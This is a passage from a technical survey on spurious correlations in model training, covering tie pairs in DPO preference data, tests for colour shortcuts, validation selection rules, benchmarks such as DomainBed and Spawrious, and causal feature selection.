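In both cases, the largest directions plausibly capture whatever the examples push the model towards most strongly and consistently. In the insecure-code data, this is the persona, which is present in every example, while the coding task is split across many kinds of vulnerability. In CivilComments, it is toxicity, which every label depends on, while the identity groups vary from comment to comment. So "shortcut" means two different things in these papers.

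One of Sun and Troitskii's experiments supports this reading. They added a marker to every negative film review and to no positive one. The pretrained model already classified the reviews with about 87% accuracy, so the marker was the only new thing to learn. After finetuning, accuracy on balanced data was about 51%. Truncation did not selectively remove the bias here. The bias disappeared only as the whole update shrank and the model returned to its pretrained state, which suggests that the largest directions encoded the shortcut too.

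The type of finetuning also matters. When the same researchers used LoRA on CivilComments, the gap stayed close to that of full finetuning at every rank they tried. They suggest that a limited rank forces the task and the shortcut into the same few directions. GRASP's experiments all used LoRA, so neither result necessarily holds in the other setting. Neither group tried the other's method on its own data, so the common rule remains a hypothesis.

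Both methods look risky for coloured digits. Colour is consistent and easy to learn, so it would probably be among the largest directions, and truncation might remove shape first. In a two-class task, colour and shape both push the output towards the same label, so a single direction could contain both. A linear probe mixes them in this way, because it measures the sum of the two features. If GRASP blocked that direction, it would also hinder the learning of shape.

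### Why preference data leaves weight on spurious features

DPO, which finetunes a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, in effect gives each answer a reward, based on how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the original model. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed the case in which this reward is a weighted sum of features. The margin of a pair is then

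m = core weight × core difference + spurious weight × spurious difference,

where each difference is the better answer's value minus the other's, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)).

Training provably leaves some weight on the spurious features, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors, as long as the weights stay fairly close to their initial values. This can happen for two reasons. Better answers may have more of the spurious feature on average; for example, they may tend to be longer. The difference in spurious features between two answers may also correlate with the difference in core features, and so help predict which answer is preferred. Both are properties of the data distribution, so more data from it does not remove them.

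A small example shows the first effect. Suppose the core features contribute a margin of 1 to every pair. The spurious feature adds c in the 90% of pairs where it favours the better answer, and subtracts c in the rest. This is the same loss that Qiu and colleagues wrote down for shape and colour. The loss is lowest at c = 1.57, whether there are a thousand pairs or a billion. Because this is larger than 1, the model prefers the worse answer whenever the spurious feature favours that answer.

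### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding *ties*, pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in spurious features. They balance the labels either by choosing at random which answer to mark as better or by including each pair twice, once with each answer marked as better. The loss function stays the same.

The core difference in a tie is zero, so its margin m comes entirely from spurious features. With both orders included, the average loss is

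½ ln(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ ln(1 + e^m),

which is smallest at m = 0. The two labels do not simply cancel, because the logistic loss reacts more strongly to errors. At a margin of 2, the label that agrees with the model pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.12, and the opposite label pushes it down with a strength of 0.88. The push disappears once the spurious weight reaches zero. With deliberate counterexamples, in which the better answer always has less of the spurious feature, training could instead make the model averse to that feature.

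Adding ties to the example above, with the core margin still at 1 and the same spurious differences, gives the following values.

| Ties as a share of all pairs | Margin from the spurious feature |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.57 |
| 10% | 1.24 |
| 25% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.51 |

With 25% ties, the spurious feature no longer outweighs the core ones. Training on ties alone would remove it completely, but the model would learn nothing about which answers are better.

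Unlike group balancing, training on ties does not require anyone to name the spurious feature. A varied set of ties reduces the weight on every spurious feature in which the paired answers differ.

To test this on a language model, Moya and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct choose between two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as the street number and the age of the building, had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in the training data.

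| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in spurious features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot in spurious features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Ties with large differences raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 23 points without reducing accuracy on familiar data. The extra data alone cannot explain this gain, because the same number of other ties helped less. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under reversed correlations stayed at about 25% as the number of strict pairs increased from 2,000 to 128,000. When a quarter of the data were ties, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs.

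In the hotel results, the model scored 87% when the correlation was reversed and 83% when there was none. If it still relied slightly on the irrelevant details, it should have done worse with the correlation reversed. The weight on some details may have become slightly negative, or the reversed test may have been easier, so the 87% does not show that reliance had fallen exactly to zero.

### Choosing and recognising ties

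A tie has no effect on training if the model already gives it a margin of zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model on the strict preferences first, calculate its margin on each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest absolute margins. In a new version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where the safer of two answers usually contained more copies of an emoji, the corresponding figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

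The main objection to tie training is that someone must recognise when two answers are equally good. This was easy in the hotel task because the researchers had defined quality themselves. For *Selective Tie Learning*, a program made the ties by changing a hotel's irrelevant fields or deleting the emojis. A similar program could recolour a digit without changing its shape. But no simple program can make an answer sound more confident and guarantee that its accuracy stays the same.

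Human or AI judges could compare the answers instead, and near-ties work almost as well as exact ties. But the spurious feature may influence the judges too. If they rate two answers equal because both look convincing, although only one is correct, training on that tie reduces the weight the model gives to correctness. Ties from careful judges can reduce the model's reliance on features that impress hasty readers, but not on features that also mislead the careful judges.

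Selecting ties by their margin could make such mistakes more harmful. A large margin may mean that the model relies on a spurious feature, but it may also mean that one answer is better and the judge missed it. The selection rule would then favour pairs that are not ties. This could not happen in the experiments on selection, because the ties were correct by construction. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties.

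## Testing for reliance on colour and choosing between remedies

Any of these remedies can fail without lowering average accuracy, so anyone who applies one has to check whether the finetuned model still uses colour. Three tests can help.

### Groups, recoloured images and reversed colours

The easiest test is to record the colour of each held-out image and calculate accuracy separately for every combination of label and colour. If two features are suspect, each group has to combine the label with both. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) uses such a dataset, UrbanCars, which has eight groups because city cars and country cars appear against urban or rural backgrounds and next to urban or rural objects, such as traffic lights or cows.

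Accuracy measured on a small group is imprecise. If a model classifies 45 of 50 minority images correctly, its true accuracy on that group could be from about 79% to 96%. A low score can also have a cause other than reliance on colour, such as a rare class, and a high score, as explained earlier, does not prove that the model ignores colour.

Changing an image's colour but not its shape, then comparing the model's outputs for the two versions, can reveal this hidden reliance. Red and green digits can be recoloured by swapping the red and green channels. The table gives the log-odds of the correct label, using the margins calculated earlier for Colored MNIST and for a network that has learned both features.

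| Predictor and image | Usual colour | Unusual colour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal ERM predictor, original Colored MNIST | 2.83 | −0.63 | 3.46 |
| Network that learned both features, clear image | 5.51 | 2.49 | 3.02 |
| The same network, blurred image | 2.51 | −0.51 | 3.02 |
| Shape-only predictor | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

The network that learned both features gets the clear image right in either colour, so a tester who counted only changed answers would miss its reliance on colour. Measuring how much the output changes reveals that reliance.

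Photographs are harder to edit, and the model may react to traces of the editing. Pasting the animal onto a different background of the *same* kind helps control for this, since any change in output then comes from the editing or from irrelevant details. Recolouring also doesn't test for reliance on features that nobody thought to change.

The third test uses new sets of images in which colour is random or reversed. On the original Colored MNIST task, simple predictors would score as follows.

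| Predictor follows | Colour right in 85% | Colour random | Colour right in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85% | 50% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| The opposite of colour | 15% | 50% | 90% |

Someone who looked only at the reversed set would choose the last predictor. One version of Fishr probably owed its high test score to the same effect. Testing on greyscale images is a poor substitute for testing on random colours, because the ERM networks of Ramé and colleagues did well on greyscale digits even though they relied on colour.

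A reversed test is also easier if the training data already include a reversal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes adding another environment to Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst environment stayed far from the median when the added environment kept the usual link between colour and label, but was much closer to it when the added environment reversed that link.

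Test accuracy also depends on how strongly the colour correlation is reversed. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which colour agreed with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p at test. At p = 0.98, test accuracy fell to 14% for ERM but stayed near 85% for a shape-only predictor. Raising p both made the model rely more on colour and made colour more misleading at test, so models trained at different values of p should be tested on the same data.

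### Why ordinary validation picks the colour model

Suppose 950 of 1,000 validation images have the usual colour for their label. One classifier uses only colour, and another uses shape and is right 90% of the time whatever the colour.

| Classifier | 950 usual images | 50 unusual images | Overall | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

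The colour classifier has the higher ordinary validation score, with 950 correct answers against 900 for the shape classifier. A larger validation set with the same mix of images would only make the wrong choice more certain. The shape classifier would score higher only if fewer than 90% of the images had the usual colour. Choosing by worst-group accuracy, or by the average of the two groups' accuracies, selects the shape classifier. The 50 unusual images are enough to detect a difference this large, but too few to separate two models that score, say, 85% and 90% on the minority.

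*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes this problem in models that locate and label vehicles. When the researchers strengthened the colour bias from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2%, but the detection score for trucks on unbiased images fell by 21%.

Two models with the same average accuracy can also differ in worst-group accuracy. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ERM and CVaR DRO, a method that concentrates on high-loss examples, both averaged 90.7% on Waterbirds. Their worst-group accuracies were 64.9% and 73.1%, although the second figure varied by about seven points between runs.

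### DomainBed and its three selection rules

The selection problem also affects published comparisons of methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common software test for methods that train on several environments and predict in a new one. It initially included nine methods and seven image datasets, among them Colored MNIST and the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues.

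The protocol hides one environment, trains on the others and repeats this for every environment. Each method gets 20 random combinations of settings, and one of three rules selects among the resulting models:

1. Choose the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments.
2. Leave out each training environment in turn, measure accuracy on it, choose the settings with the best average, and retrain on all the training environments.
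3. Choose the highest accuracy on labelled images from the hidden environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle rule and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods.

Repeating the whole study three times with new random choices meant training 45,900 networks. The last two columns of the table come from Colored MNIST with the reversed environment hidden.

| Selection rule | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | ERM, reversed colours | IRM, reversed colours |
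|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Leave one environment out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 30.0% | 65.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. Under the first rule, ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger pretrained network, careful tuning and heavy data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

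IRM's accuracy fell to 10.1% on reversed colours because of the same selection problem. Among 20 runs, the run with the highest accuracy in the training environments is likely to be one where the penalty failed to suppress colour. The second rule does not help, because colour also predicts the label in the environment it leaves out. If there are only two training environments, leaving one out also means that IRM trains on a single environment and has no other to compare it with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

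On every dataset except the two based on MNIST, they augmented the training images by randomly altering their colours and turning 10% of the images grey. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features. Randomising colour would have defeated the purpose of the Colored MNIST test, but a practitioner who knows that colour is irrelevant can do it in training.

ERM and IRM still performed about equally well in October 2026. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compares them on three DomainBed datasets with frozen pretrained features. ERM scored 62.2%, 74.3% and 56.5%, and IRM scored 62.2%, 74.5% and 56.1%.

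### Whether the benchmarks could have shown a difference

A tie between ERM and IRM is informative only if relying on spurious features would have lowered the test score. On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in the test environment, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that such benchmarks cannot measure robustness to spurious correlations. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and prove that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked show the pattern.

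If 92% of the images in a new environment have the usual colour, the colour classifier from the validation example scores 92% and the shape classifier scores 90%, so the colour classifier still wins, as it did in validation. If only half of the images have the usual colour, the colour classifier scores 50% and the shape classifier still scores 90%. The shape classifier now wins, so only this second environment penalises reliance on colour.

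Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that only one of their datasets, Colored MNIST, clearly tests a correlation shift. *OoD Bench* (2022) finds that methods that do well on one kind of shift have limitations on the other. DomainBed's results are therefore good evidence that IRM does not generally improve on ERM, but weak evidence about colour shortcuts.

Stanford HAI's article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs that had learned to look for the chest tube doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. The model would fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. The article also advises against averaging results over datasets, because the average can hide a failure on one of them.

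Averaging within a dataset can hide failures too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard test sets for subsets on which models with higher accuracy in the training environments tended to have lower test accuracy. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test images. Because the method looks for such subsets, finding them does not show how often a deployed model would meet similar images.

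*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that label noise can produce the same inverse relation, using artificial and real datasets that also contained irrelevant features. The original Colored MNIST is an extreme example.

### Spawrious, a harder test

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that deliberately changes the correlation between dog breed and background. It contains 152,064 generated photographs of four breeds against six kinds of background. In the one-to-one version, each breed appears against its usual background in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. In the test images, each breed appears against a background that was paired with a different breed in training.

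In the many-to-many version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another. The pairs swap at test time. Lynch and colleagues finetuned networks pretrained on ImageNet and chose settings based on accuracy in the training environments. The table shows average test accuracy over six versions of the task.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1% | 70.2% |
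| IRM | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO | 63.5% | 72.6% |
| CORAL | 70.8% | 77.5% |

All the methods scored 98–99% on new images from the training environments, so ordinary validation could barely have distinguished them. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of features across environments, beat ERM by more than seven points with both networks. IRM did worse than ERM with the smaller network and slightly better with the larger one.

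The many-to-many version is an unfair test of invariance because the pair of backgrounds perfectly indicates the pair of breeds in both training environments. A rule such as "desert or mountain means bulldog or dachshund" is invariant in training, so comparing the environments gives no reason to reject it. This is the problem of too few environments again. Better networks can still improve performance in general when a correlation is reversed. ERM gained seven points just from the larger ResNet.

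Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the task. For a finetuning set with a simple colour shortcut, Colored MNIST or Waterbirds is probably a better guide than a collection of photographs and sketches. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* gives a reason: methods that use groups are suited to spurious signals that are simple and shift strongly, but not to the subtle shifts in DomainBed's photographs.

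### Comparisons on pretrained models

Good results on a benchmark may owe more to pretraining than to the finetuning method. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask whether this explains recent progress. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), DomainBed's protocol does not address pretrained weights, which may carry information about the supposedly unseen test environment. A fair comparison has to use the same pretrained model for every method.

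Jiang and Teney (2024) made such a comparison in *OOD-Chameleon*. They resampled CelebA into 720 small tasks with different sizes and imbalances, then trained new last layers on frozen pretrained models. One of the five methods, *logit adjustment*, requires a larger margin on minority groups. The table gives worst-group *error* with CLIP features on CelebA tasks and on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the spurious feature is whether the picture was taken indoors.

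| Method | CelebA tasks | MetaShift tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.1% | 35.6% |
| Group DRO | 45.7% | 33.4% |
| Oversampling the minority | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Subsampling the majority | 41.6% | 28.3% |
| Logit adjustment | 41.4% | 28.0% |
| A method predicted separately for each task | 39.1% | 27.2% |
| The best method for each task, in hindsight | 36.3% | 24.5% |

For the second-to-last row, Jiang and Teney trained a small network to predict the best method from a task's size, imbalances and similar properties. They also trained a decision tree for the same purpose and drew practical rules from it. When the correlation is strong, subsampling suits datasets that are not too small, and logit adjustment suits small ones. Group DRO is more useful when there is plenty of data and a fairly large shift. ERM or oversampling is best for mild correlations.

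The five methods did not include IRM, and all except ERM used group labels. Jiang and Teney also used the same hyperparameters for every run, which may have disadvantaged group DRO because it depends heavily on regularisation.

A remedy can also make a pretrained model worse on ordinary inputs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes finetuning two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on images in which a spurious feature misleads the model. As the share of such images in the finetuning set grew, both models improved on kinds of spurious correlation absent from training, but got worse on ordinary images. The final check should therefore include images with no known shortcut.

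### Whether to ignore colour at all

On the original Colored MNIST, a model that ignores colour is ten points less accurate than one that relies on it while the correlation holds. It is more accurate only where colour predicts the label correctly in fewer than 75% of images, so the choice depends on how much the correlation could plausibly change.

Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose a way to avoid the choice by relearning how to use colour in each new environment, without labels. The method first needs a predictor that uses only shape. This predictor labels a batch of images from the new environment, and the method uses these imperfect labels to estimate how colour relates to the true label there.

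Take the reversed environment, where colour is right 10% of the time and shape 75%. Colour agrees with the shape predictor's answer when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.30.

Shape is right 75% of the time, so we can work out colour's true reliability, c, from the 30% we observe. Solving 0.75c + 0.25(1 − c) = 0.30 gives c = 0.10. The combined predictor adds the log-odds of the two features, as in the ERM calculation, but the value for colour is now −2.20 instead of +1.73. It therefore predicts the opposite of what colour indicates and is right 90% of the time, 15 points more than the shape predictor that supplied the labels.

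Eastwood and colleagues proved that this procedure finds the best predictor, given enough unlabelled data, if three conditions hold:

- The core feature has the same relation to the label in every environment.
- It helps to predict the label in the new environment.
- The core and spurious features are independent once the label and the environment are fixed.

The original Colored MNIST meets all three. Ahuja and colleagues' confounded version, where colour indicates whether the label was flipped, violates the third. The shape predictor can be weak, but the correction then magnifies the sampling error in the observed agreement, doubling it at 75% accuracy and multiplying it by ten at 55%.

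The procedure also needs a batch of images from one environment and a predictor that ignores colour. If the "shape" predictor still uses colour, as networks trained with IRMv1 often do, its labels will agree with colour too often and the method may restore the shortcut. The possible gain is small for most hand-labelled images, where colour adds little once the shape is clear.

### Causal features in real tables

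Tabular data poses a broader challenge to invariance. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they selected the variables that plausibly cause the outcome, then compared models trained on those variables with models trained on all the available variables.

The models trained on all the columns were more accurate in every task than those trained only on the causal columns, in both familiar and new environments. Their accuracy also fell no further when the environment changed. Methods designed to learn causal predictors did no better than ordinary training on the causal columns. Nastl and Hardt conclude that practitioners might as well train the best possible model on all the available columns.

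*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the supposedly causal columns changed their relation to the outcome between environments, while some non-causal columns kept theirs. On this view, the study shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction often fail in real tabular data, but it does not test what happens when they hold.

That is a fair point about the theory, but it is of little help to a practitioner, whose data must still satisfy the assumptions. The study is less relevant to a known colour shortcut. If using every column always helps in the new environment, no spurious column's relation to the label can have reversed strongly enough to outweigh the benefit of the other columns. Both results support measuring how a feature's relation to the label varies before discarding the feature, whether or not it is a cause.

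### Matching the remedy to the data

The choice of remedy depends mostly on what information the user has besides the images and labels. Whichever remedy they choose, they should reserve some images with recorded colours for the final tests and not use them to train the model or choose settings.

| What the user has | Remedy to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Environments in which the strength of the colour correlation clearly differs | ERM first, then an invariance penalty such as V-REx or Fishr | Ordinary validation selects a run that still uses colour |
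| Group labels for the training images | Subsampling, or group DRO with strong regularisation if the data are plentiful | Too few minority images, or a second spurious feature that nobody labelled |
| A small balanced set | Finetuning with ERM, then retraining the last layer on the balanced set | The network's features do not capture shape well enough |
| None of these, but colour is known to be irrelevant and easy to edit | Random recolouring of the training images | The model switches to another shortcut, such as background texture |
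| None of these, and the spurious feature is unknown | A strong pretrained model with well-tuned ERM, or Just Train Twice | Without group labels, nobody can choose the settings well or confirm that the remedy worked |
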